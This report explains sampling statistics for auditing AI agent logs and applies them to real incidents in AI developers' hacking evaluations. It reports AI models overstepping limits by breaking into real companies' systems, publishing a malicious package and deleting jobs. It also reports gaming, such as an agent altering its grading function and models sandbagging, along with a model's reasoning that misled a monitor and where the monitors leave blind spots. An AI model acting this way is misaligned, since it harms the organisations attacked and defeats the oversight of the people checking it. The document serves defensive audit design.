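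To estimate the monitor's sensitivity, the laboratory needs the number of high-risk runs in both piles. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from an association of specialists in electronic evidence, recommends sampling the documents that reviewers have already read and classified as well as the null set, because an elusion sample, drawn only from the null set, can overstate the share of relevant documents found. This method works only for fairly common faults. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* notes that useful estimates become increasingly burdensome to obtain when the proportion of relevant documents is very low.

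If all 100 of the laboratory's unflagged reviews are clean, up to 3% of the unflagged runs, or about 2,800, could still be high-risk. Given the eight high-risk runs in the flagged pile, the monitor could be catching anywhere from 0.3% to 80% of high-risk runs. After a year of clean results, the reviewers would have read 5,200 unflagged logs, and the upper bound would fall to about 55 unflagged high-risk runs a week, provided that neither the agents nor the monitor had changed.

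An elusion test of this size can reveal a large blind spot. If a fault in the logging system hid the actions of one type of agent, and that agent produced 5% of the unflagged runs, the reviewers would have a 99% chance of opening at least one of its logs in the first week. The chance to find such a fault is a good reason to give up eight percentage points of detection probability.

### How good the monitors are

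To measure a monitor's sensitivity, researchers need logs whose correct labels they already know. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had begun using AI monitors to look for behaviour that could spoil its results, but had no way of knowing how reliable the monitors were. Its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) therefore contains agents' logs that people have reviewed and labelled, including many confirmed to be harmless.

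Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's tests with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They measured how well monitors detected reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. In one case, an agent found that it shared some software with the program that graded its work, and altered the grading function so that it always passed. Every monitor detected this. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

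The running example's monitor therefore spots sandbagging about as well as the best monitors in that test. It is hard to say whether real monitors would do as well on high-risk runs. Researchers produced most of the sandbagging cases by telling a model to fail on purpose and then editing those instructions out of its reasoning. An agent that hid its intentions unprompted might leave different or fewer traces.

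Hall and Thompson concluded that the monitors were extremely useful for assessing how common misbehaviour is, but not yet suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case. The first of these uses relies on a simple correction. If a laboratory knows the monitor's error rates, it can calculate the prevalence from the share of runs flagged:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

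If 12.5% of runs are flagged, the example's monitor implies a prevalence of 7.5/75, or 10%. Nobody has to know which flags are correct.

The correction fails for rare behaviour. Ten high-risk runs among 100,000 raise the share of flagged runs from 5% to 5.0075%. To detect that increase, the laboratory would need to know the false-alarm rate to within 0.0075 percentage points, which would take about 32 million reliably labelled harmless runs. Monitors can estimate the prevalence of ordinary cheating, but for high-risk runs they are useful mainly for helping reviewers choose which runs to examine.

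Two of the most capable models that Hall and Thompson tried, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs, though the researchers suspected that a different prompt would have worked. Monitors may also trust the logs too readily. Hall and Thompson quote METR's report on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to AI because they had so much material, and found that one model often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose log it was reading.

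### Checking only the suspicious actions

Reading every log with a capable model is expensive, so a laboratory may want to choose which logs the model reads, as well as which ones its reviewers read. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested a system that limits the model's reading while the agent is still working. Simple rules check each action before the agent takes it. Some rules match single actions, such as a command that deletes files, and others match sequences, such as reading sensitive data and then sending a message to an outside address. If a rule matches, an AI auditor reads the recent log and classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the system flags the run, blocks the action and stops the agent.

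A second AI improved the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using examples of harmful runs the system had missed and harmless ones it had flagged. The researchers then tested the result on 149 recorded runs of office tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe runs detected | False alarms | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI audit of every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
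| Audit triggered by the original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Audit triggered by the improved rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The improved rules cut the cost by 69% and lowered the detection rate by nine percentage points. For a laboratory with few human reviewers, they could be better than auditing everything, even if AI audits were free. At these rates, auditing every action would flag about 11,800 of the example's 100,000 runs, and reading 500 of those would give reviewers a 30% chance of finding a high-risk run. The improved rules would flag about 5,900 runs, and reading 500 of those would give them about a 47% chance.

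However, the test set for that comparison contained only 68 safe runs, so a false-alarm rate of 5.9% means four false alarms. In an earlier check on 74 other runs, the improved system wrongly flagged 24% of the safe ones. At that rate, the flagged pile would grow to about 24,000 runs, and the chance of finding a high-risk run would fall to about 15%.

The detection rate is also uncertain. Of the 59 unsafe runs that the improved system detected, 14 counted as detections only because the auditing model's safety filter refused the request. Zhang and colleagues treat a refusal as a flag, which is sensible because refusals happened mostly with unsafe runs. But if refusals did not count, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. The researchers also left out runs on which the benchmark's two sets of labels disagreed, which are presumably harder to judge.

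Auditing every action caught ten unsafe runs that the improved system missed. In five of them, no rule matched the harmful action. Two of those five involved clicks in a web browser, which the log recorded by number without the button's text, so no rule could detect what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the auditor examined the relevant actions but judged them too leniently. Auditing a sample of the actions that no rule selected would reveal harmful actions the rules miss, just as an elusion test does for whole runs.

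### Using scores that may be wrong

A monitor that performed well in tests may do badly on a new version of an agent. Financial auditors face a similar risk when they use AI to score transactions, because they often train the system on other companies' accounts. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows how to benefit from such scores without relying on their accuracy.

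Their auditor wants to estimate what fraction of a company's recorded money is misstated. Ideally, the chance of selecting each transaction would be proportional to the amount of money wrong in it. Dividing the misstated amount in any selected transaction by its selection probability would then give the same total, so checking one transaction would be enough. The auditor doesn't know those amounts in advance, but if the AI's scores are close to the truth, selecting transactions in proportion to their value multiplied by their score comes close to this ideal.

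The method requires a guarantee about the scores, for example that each is within 10% of the true figure. Without one, a badly misstated transaction might have a score near zero. The auditor would almost never select it, and its weight would be enormous if they did. For scores of unknown quality, Shekhar and colleagues therefore recommend selecting transactions by value alone and using the scores afterwards to adjust the estimate.

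Software can score every item, so reviewers know the population's average score and can use it to adjust an estimate from a random sample. Statisticians call a score used this way a control variate. Suppose a monitor gives the week's 100,000 runs an average suspicion score of 10, but the 500 runs in a plain random sample average 12. By chance, the sample contains too many suspicious-looking runs. If high scores have tended to go with faults in the runs reviewed so far, the reviewers should lower their estimate of the fault rate slightly. If scores and faults have been unrelated, they should leave the estimate unchanged.

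By chance, the sample's average score is too high about as often as it is too low, so the adjustments cancel out over many samples and cannot bias the estimate, however poor the scores are. Poor scores only fail to improve the estimate's precision. In simulations with 200 transactions, accurate scores greatly reduced the number that auditors had to check, but this reduction shrank towards zero as the scores became less accurate.

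Control variates can make estimates of common faults more precise, but they barely help with high-risk runs. The method relies on faults that reviewers have already found, and in most weeks they find no high-risk runs. Scores help with high-risk runs only if they influence which runs the reviewers read, and poor scores then do harm. The weighted estimate remains valid as long as every run keeps a known chance of selection, but the reviewers may spend most of their time on the wrong logs.

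### Looking at results as they come in

Reviewers tend to look at the results before they have read all 500 logs. They may want to stop early if the runs are clearly fine, or read another 200 if something looks odd. This makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of being wrong if reviewers calculate it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If they recalculate it after every log, they have many chances to be wrong, and will eventually reach a false conclusion if they continue long enough. A team that stops reading as soon as the error rate looks acceptable will therefore pass too many bad weeks.

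A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each review, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Reviewers can look at it as often as they like, stop for any reason, and continue later.

*RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) describes how election officials can use confidence sequences in a risk-limiting audit, which checks the announced winner against the paper ballots. Suppose the officials have announced that Alice beat Bob. The auditors draw ballots at random and record 1 for a vote for Alice, 0 for a vote for Bob and 0.5 for an invalid ballot. Alice won if the average over all ballots is above 0.5. The auditors update their confidence sequence after each ballot and can confirm the result as soon as its lower end rises above 0.5. If that never happens, they count every ballot and learn the true result. With a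 risk limit of 5%, an incorrect result has at most a 5% chance of being confirmed. Officials can also switch to a full hand count at any point without increasing that risk.

The intervals come from an imaginary betting game. To test whether the prevalence of high-risk runs could be p, a reviewer starts with one euro and bets that the next run will be harmless, at odds that would be fair if p were correct. If the reviewer stakes a share s of their money each time, a harmless run multiplies it by 1 + s × p/(1 − p), and a high-risk run multiplies it by 1 − s. If p is correct, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 euros is at most one in 20, by Ville's inequality. If it reaches 20 euros, the reviewer can therefore rule out p with 95% confidence. The confidence sequence consists of all the values of p that the reviewer has not yet ruled out.

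If the reviewer bets everything each time, 500 clean reviews rule out any prevalence above 0.6%, the same bound as the rule of three. But the first high-risk run leaves the reviewer with nothing left to bet, so further reviews cannot lower the bound. If the reviewer bets half each time, the bound after 500 clean reviews is twice as high, about 1.2%, but one high-risk run among the 500 raises it only to about 1.5%. Betting less therefore makes the bound less precise but lets the reviewer continue after a bad result. Shekhar and colleagues build their intervals from the same kind of game and adjust the stakes according to earlier results. More recently, *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) used this kind of game to audit labelled data. Its method also covers recall, which for a monitor is the same as sensitivity.

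For a laboratory, confidence sequences are most useful for common faults. If a week's rate of coding errors was clearly acceptable, reviewers could stop early and spend the time saved on flagged runs. But an election audit is quick only when the result is not close. In one simulated example from Waudby-Smith and colleagues, the vote was exactly tied, and the auditors needed 975 ballots to rule out a 45% share for Alice and could never rule out a tie. A laboratory that wants to confirm that a week contained no high-risk runs would have to review nearly every run, just as an official checking an election decided by a single vote would have to count nearly every ballot.

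Election audits also depend on a trustworthy set of paper ballots and on officials who can count them all if necessary. The laboratory cannot read every log, so if its audit did not confirm that the week was safe, it would have to discard the results or restrict the agents.

### Audits that follow the evidence

An experienced reviewer who finds a problem will usually look for more like it. Inverse weights can correct for this if the reviewer sets each run's chance of selection before every draw, but people who follow hunches rarely do. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), Zhou, Vossler and colleagues asked what an auditor can still conclude after choosing freely where to look and when to stop.

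An audit that seeks out difficult cases cannot estimate a system's average performance. But it can test the claim that the system has no failure mode, meaning a sizeable group of cases on which its performance falls below a set standard. The auditor picks a group that looks weak, draws a random case from it and bets that the system will fail. If the system meets the standard in every group, the auditor cannot expect to make money, however they choose the groups, so reaching 20 euros is strong evidence that the system falls below the standard in at least one group.

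Zhou and colleagues tested the method on software that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing problems, from medical notes. The software agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy on individual topics ranged from 58% to 100%. They set the standard at 83%. An auditor who suspected the worst topic could bet that its true accuracy was 58%. Each error would then multiply the auditor's money by about 2.5 and each correct answer by about 0.7, so reaching 20 euros would take roughly 20 cases. The automated auditor in the experiment was not given the topics, but it learned from the text of the questions to concentrate on the weak topics. In another experiment, with artificially weakened answers to science questions, an auditor who knew exactly where the weakness lay needed only 15 to 25 cases.

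Passing a system is harder than failing it. The auditor has to set a budget of cases in advance. Zhou and colleagues proved that no valid method can reliably pass the system before that budget is used up, because the remaining cases might still reveal a failure mode. A pass means only that this auditor found nothing. In the experiments, auditors with fixed plans were bad at finding failure modes, so they often passed systems that had one. When the system was sound, the better auditors needed more cases to pass it.

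The method suits a laboratory that suspects its agents often fail at a certain kind of task, but it does not cover the ten high-risk runs. In the experiments, a failure mode had to make up at least 5% of all cases, which in the example would be 5,000 runs. Even if all ten high-risk runs belonged to one such group, 99.8% of the group would be harmless, and its average would look acceptable. Lowering the minimum size to ten runs would allow them to count as a failure mode, but the auditor would then have to guess which ten of the 100,000 runs to choose.

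## What AI developers' own sampled checks caught and missed

The ten high-risk runs in the running example are invented, but Anthropic has published enough about a real case to repeat the calculations. In a few tests in 2026, its models broke into other organisations' computers, and the company's routine checks did not reveal this. Anthropic found most of these runs in July, when it searched its tests for them, and the last one in August, while preparing records for an outside investigator.

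### Six harmful runs among 141,006

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can hack. In one common test, called a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Testers may repeat one evaluation hundreds or thousands of times. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward.

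On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. By the end of the second day, the company had found three incidents involving six runs.

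In all six runs, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the same challenge, whose fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and each time it attacked the real company. In these runs, it extracted passwords and reached a live database of customer or business records. In a separate challenge, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

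All six runs were high-risk because they gave a model unauthorised access to real systems and a competent reviewer would have stopped them. The earliest dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed either, so the company could not have relied on them to report the problem.

### What a random sample would have found

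Six runs in 141,006 is a prevalence of 0.0043%, less than half that in the running example. By the detection formula, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4.2% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have had to read about 55,400 logs, or 39% of the total. The harmful runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so their logs are long. Even at one hour per log, reading 55,400 logs would take one person about 28 years of full-time work.

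If all 1,000 logs had been clean, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.3%, or about 420 harmful runs. Anthropic could then have correctly reported that serious misbehaviour affected fewer than one run in 300 without knowing about any of the six harmful runs.

Anthropic's account does not give the size of its routine sample. A 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. The software reviewing the sample would then have had to detect it. Any small sample would therefore be likely to raise no alarm before July, so the lack of one does not show that the sample was drawn badly, and was only very weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

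By the same arithmetic, a small random sample is much more likely to catch a harmful run when such runs are common. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anyone who read 11 of the 43 logs at random would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one of those nine runs.

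If AISI's 43 runs had been part of Anthropic's 141,006, there would have been 15 harmful runs in total, and a random sample of 1,000 would have had only a 10% chance of finding any of them. A small group hardly changes the average of such a large population, even when one in five of its runs is harmful. This is a strong argument for making runs with real internet access and reduced safeguards a separate stratum, because reviewing a dozen runs from that stratum could reveal a problem that a thousand reviews of the whole population would probably miss.

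### Sampling by evaluation

Four of the six harmful runs came from one evaluation, and the other two came from two other evaluations. Whether this clustering helps reviewers depends on what they look for. Anthropic does not say how many evaluations the 141,006 runs belonged to. Suppose there were 141, with about 1,000 runs each, and a configuration mistake had left the internet open in only the three with harmful runs.

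If reviewers chose one evaluation at random and read all its logs, they would have a 3 in 141 (2.1%) chance of finding a harmful run. That is half the chance with a simple random sample of 1,000 logs, because four of the harmful runs are in the same evaluation and reviewers gain little from finding all four at once. If they read seven logs from each evaluation, 987 in total, the chance would again be about 4%, and every run would have almost the same inclusion probability as in a simple random sample.

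Reviewers would do far better to look for the open connection that made the attacks possible. Every run of a misconfigured evaluation presumably had that connection, whether or not the model used it. If the log of every such run showed that the internet was reachable, reviewers could read one log from each of the 141 evaluations and be certain to find all three mistakes.

Real logs would be less helpful, because a model that solves the challenge in the intended way may never use the connection. If only one log in ten from a misconfigured evaluation showed any sign of the mistake, reading seven logs per evaluation would have a 52% chance of exposing a particular mistake and an 89% chance of exposing at least one of the three. That is still about twenty times the chance of finding a harmful run with the same amount of reading.

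An engineer could also check for an open connection without reading any logs, by trying to reach an outside website from each test environment before the runs start. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. This kind of check is easy and powerful, but somebody has to think of the fault in advance. Before July, neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built these evaluations, knew that the connection was open.

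### The batch that the search missed

The July search was a full review by software, so it had no sampling risk, but it still missed an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The missed transcripts came from a set of tests that also turned out to have had internet access. Staff identified them in August while assembling material for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents.

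The missed set contained a fourth incident, a single run from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The sampling frame, the list of runs to review, was incomplete. This run was apparently not on it, so reviewers would not have found it even if they had read all 141,006 logs without a mistake.

Anthropic then greatly widened its search, scanning about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, the logs of subordinate agents, and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

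People could not have done the second stage by hand. Anthropic's reviewers read roughly 50 transcripts a week from its internal monitoring, and at that rate 9.2 million would take more than 3,500 years. Random sampling would also have been impractical, because reviewers would have had to sample about 167 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the seven harmful runs.

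The result is reassuring, but its value depends on what share of serious incidents the scan would detect. It found all four known incidents, but a scan that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The test was also easier than it looks because Anthropic had already found these incidents with similar methods, and incidents that one AI search misses may be hard for the next one to find too.

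The first stage needs a separate check, because Claude never reviewed the other 472 million transcripts. An elusion test, which samples the discarded material, could reveal a large gap, such as a type of log that does not record web addresses, but it could not rule out a few missed incidents. If a sample of 3,000 discarded transcripts contained no incidents, the upper bound on the share of discarded transcripts with incidents would be 0.1%, or about 472,000 transcripts.

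Anthropic's conclusion also covered only cases as serious as the four incidents. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, some on websites run by US government agencies. In some, a model exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and in others it submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The company judged the impact minimal. A laboratory that reports how many harmful runs it found should therefore state how serious a run had to be to count, because a search that finds no cases at one threshold may find many at a lower one.

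### When the log persuades the reader

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before the model takes it, caught these behaviours reliably. Another set of monitors, which review the model's reasoning after the fact, caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 run, the one that concerned the company most. According to Anthropic, the model's reasoning in that run repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. Using these monitors on every transcript instead of a sample would therefore not have caught the run.

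People can make the same mistake. Anthropic's staff found the right log but partly misread it. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values or judgement, largely because the models had written that they believed their targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a biased way, and Anthropic said that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account.

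One of Anthropic's experiments suggests a possible remedy. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions from the run, without the surrounding text, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results real, whereas the model's reasoning in the original run had clearly treated incoming evidence as real only about 1% of the time. A monitor that sometimes reads isolated results might therefore be harder to mislead than one that always reads the whole run. Anthropic did not test this as a monitoring method, and reading isolated results would presumably miss harm that becomes clear only over many steps.

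### Sampling rates for internal use

Anthropic's staff also use agents for everyday research and engineering, and the company samples that activity at several rates. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes this monitoring. The report covers the period up to 15 July, before the search for incidents began. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

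In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi quotes the description of the monitoring in condensed form. One AI monitor reads only what the model writes, and another also reads the instructions and information the model received. Both look for signs of sabotage, deception or attempts to avoid oversight. The rates apply to most internal users. The last column of the table shows how often a behaviour would have to occur for a monitor to have a 95% chance of reading at least one instance, assuming each instance is equally likely to be selected.

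| Type of internal activity | Share that a monitor reads | Occurrences needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | 100% | 1 |
| Potentially impactful actions by the most common coding agents, read with their context | 25% | 11 |
| Other replies with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other activity with signs of tool use | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
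| All activity, as an extra sample taken inconsistently | 0.02% | about 15,000 |

This design is stratified, like those in the previous section, and its rates are highest where agents can do the most. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security aspects, adds that about half of the text from agent software reaches the monitor that reads the context. The rates are for everyday internal use, so they do not show how likely Anthropic was to catch the July incidents, which happened in evaluations.

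Anthropic's case for low risk relies partly on the argument, as thezvi summarises it, that a model would have to think about causing a catastrophe so often before succeeding that the monitors would catch it at least once. The table shows that this depends on how much of the activity the monitors read. If an agent tried to sabotage research a dozen times through a common coding tool, the monitors would very probably read at least one attempt. In the activity sampled at 0.2%, there is about a 98% chance that they would read none of the dozen.

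The argument is stronger if the monitor samples individual actions instead of whole runs. The Mythos 5 run contained about 1,880 actions, and the model used roughly 56 of them to publish its first malicious package. A monitor that read a random 1% of all runs would have a 1% chance of opening this one. Reading a random 1% of all actions would involve about the same amount of text but give it a 43% chance of seeing at least one of those 56. However, a single action, such as registering an email account, may look innocent even when it is part of a harmful plan.

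A second stage of software filters the flagged replies and passes the most worrying cases to human reviewers, who read about 50 a week. thezvi reports that this stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 in Anthropic's tests but discarded most of the true cases for two of the behaviours tested. If it discarded half the true cases from the activity sampled at 25%, each harmful action would have a 12.5% chance of being sampled and kept. It would then take 23 harmful actions, instead of 11, for a 95% chance that at least one was kept.

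The filtering is necessary because people can read so few of the flagged transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues, drawing on Anthropic's disclosures, put the number flagged at roughly 100,000 a week, of which reviewers read 50, or one in 2,000. Software chooses those 50 for their apparent severity, so reviewers can't generalize from them to the rest. Drawing even five of the 50 at random from all flagged transcripts would give an unbiased check on the ranking, though a weak one.

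Some activity has no chance of being selected. Anthropic excludes some non-coding work from this monitoring, although it keeps logs of most of it. It also skips steps in which the model uses no tools, reasoning that these cannot do damage directly. thezvi objects that a monitoring system should never create completely safe zones and proposes giving every output a small random chance of selection. That would remove the blind spots, but at a rate of 0.02%, the sample would be useful only for behaviour that occurs thousands of times.

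According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started other agents, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of it from the missing jobs. Raising any of the rates in the table would not have helped, because the employee's AI use was outside the monitored area. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a log.

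### Would Anthropic have found the incidents by itself?

Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents (Casar, 2026). He pointed out that Anthropic did not start looking until two days after OpenAI's disclosure. He also complained that the company had not said which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident a week later.

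Anthropic has described its search as proactive and noted that it found the incidents before the affected organisations did. Both points are fair, but neither answers Casar's objection, because the search was a response to another company's bad news. In July, Anthropic conceded that real-time monitoring, or a more thorough review of transcripts or network records, could have revealed the problem sooner.

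The arithmetic mostly supports Casar, though "ever" is too strong. If Anthropic's routine checks had covered 1% of these transcripts and recognised every harmful run among them, they would have found one in every hundred harmful runs on average. There were six harmful runs in roughly three months, or two a month, so the first detection would have taken about four years. With a 10% sample, it would have taken about five months. These estimates are optimistic, since at least one of Anthropic's own monitors would have misread the Mythos 5 run.

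Casar's questions about coverage also affect how to interpret the 0.0043% rate. If the 141,006 runs included many simple tests in which a model had little opportunity to do harm, the rate among the dangerous tests was much higher. Without a breakdown by model and type of evaluation, outsiders cannot tell which groups of runs most need full review.

Since July, Anthropic has no longer relied on sampled checks for its internal hacking evaluations. Software now monitors them in real time for attempts to escape the test environment and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic has put a similar system into training environments it considers higher-risk, and has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It has also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased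 models with reduced safeguards to monitor their runs continuously.

Anthropic also ran monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. The monitors found several configuration mistakes that models had made use of, although none led to a break-in outside the test environment. Such near misses are probably much more common than serious harm, so a laboratory that counts them can notice a weakness with a modest sample, months before a sample that size would be likely to include a harmful run.

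Real-time blocking suits this kind of harm much better than sampling does, because it can stop the first harmful run. But the laboratory then depends on the software's sensitivity, and there is still little evidence about that. Catching all three known incidents would be compatible with a sensitivity as low as 37%, even if the incidents were randomly selected, and these were the incidents that prompted Anthropic to build its new monitors.

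### Other developers and outside investigators

Anthropic's figures are unusually detailed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published what share of their internal agent activity their monitors or staff review. Without that figure, it is hard to interpret any report that their checks have found nothing serious. If there were six harmful runs, a 1% sample would miss all of them 94% of the time, while a 39% sample would do so only 5% of the time.

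Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave outside investigators at METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Investigators can use this access to learn how a model tends to behave. To judge a company's own checks, they would also need to know which runs the company recorded, how it chose which of them to review, and what the reviewers decided.

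In August METR proposed that developers go further by tracking incidents systematically and commissioning deep investigations of the worst ones, led or reviewed by independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

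Reviewers' terms of access have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. They expected future reviews to have different terms. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether there were redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material, under the approach to risk assessment it had published in October.

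METR agreed in that review that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. An outside reviewer with enough data can therefore reach a less reassuring conclusion than the company did.

For the hacking incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period in which they occurred, and to let employees share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended. Even with this access, a random sample of 1,000 of the 481 million transcripts would have about a one in 69,000 chance of including any of the seven harmful runs.

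Investigators could use their time better by testing the search itself. They could insert transcripts of known harmful behaviour, without telling the company which ones, and count how many the scan finds. They could also compare the list of transcripts with independent records, such as bills for computing time, to see whether any runs are missing. Anthropic's staff already came across one such gap, the batch with the fourth incident, while gathering transcripts for METR.

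## Reviewers' mistakes and incomplete records

The detection formula assumes that reviewers recognise every high-risk run they open and that every run is on their list. Both assumptions failed at Anthropic, where staff partly misread a log they had found and their first search missed a whole batch of transcripts. Auditors use the term non-sampling risk for the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any reason other than having examined only part of the population. A larger sample can partly compensate for high-risk runs that reviewers fail to recognise, but not for runs missing from the list.

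### Correcting for missed cases

Suppose a share p of runs is high-risk and reviewers recognise a share s of the high-risk runs they read. Each randomly chosen run then produces a finding with a chance of p × s, and a sample of n runs produces none with a chance of (1 − ps)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the size of clean sample needed for 95% confidence:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps)

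For rare faults, the required number of logs is close to 3/(ps), which is the rule of three divided by the reviewers' sensitivity, s. Reviewers who recognise only half of the high-risk runs must read twice as many logs to support the same claim as reviewers who recognise all of them.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, from July 2026, uses this calculation to plan reviews of the tests that measure what AI agents can do. To rule out a flaw in 5% or more of a test's transcripts, a perfect reader needs 59 clean ones. A reader with 80% sensitivity needs about 75, and one with 50% needs about 120. The paper treats 80% as a cautious assumption for people and 50% as one for AI scanners. It also assumes somebody confirms each suspected flaw before counting it.

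The table applies the correction to the running example, with ten high-risk runs among 100,000.

| Sensitivity | High-risk runs still possible after 500 clean reviews | Chance that 500 reviews find at least one of the ten | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 600 | 4.9% | 25,900 |
| 80% | 750 | 3.9% | 32,400 |
| 50% | 1,200 | 2.5% | 51,800 |
| 20% | 3,000 | 1.0% | out of reach |

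At 20% sensitivity, reviewers who read all 100,000 logs would have only an 89% chance of recognising at least one of the ten high-risk runs. If the week contained a single high-risk run, reviewers who read every log would have a chance of finding it equal to their sensitivity, so even good reviewers with 80% sensitivity would miss it one time in five.

It is hard to know what value of s to use. In the July paper, the sensitivity of AI scanners ranged from 17% to 93%, depending on the model and the type of flaw. The researchers calculated that they would need about 100 confirmed flaws to measure a sensitivity of 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. If one transcript in ten has the flaw, people must read about 1,000 transcripts to find 100. At the running example's prevalence, they would have to read a million. The researchers had trouble reaching 100 even after oversampling transcripts that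 the scanners had flagged. They also measured the scanners against human judgements and acknowledged that people may have missed some flaws too, so the true sensitivities could be lower.

When researchers deliberately plant flaws in machine-learning research code, both AI auditors and people with AI help locate them only about half the time.

### Careful samples and hurried full reviews

Reading every log removes sampling risk, but it can increase the number of mistakes if reviewers have to hurry. Suppose all ten high-risk runs are among 1,000 runs that used a new tool, and the reviewers have time to read 500 logs at 45 minutes each. They could read a random half of the 1,000 carefully or all of them at about 22 minutes each. If careful reviewers recognize 80% of the high-risk runs they read, they would find four of the ten on average. Hurried reviewers would find more only if they recognized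 over 40%. If they recognized 20%, they would find two, although they could truthfully report that they had checked every run.

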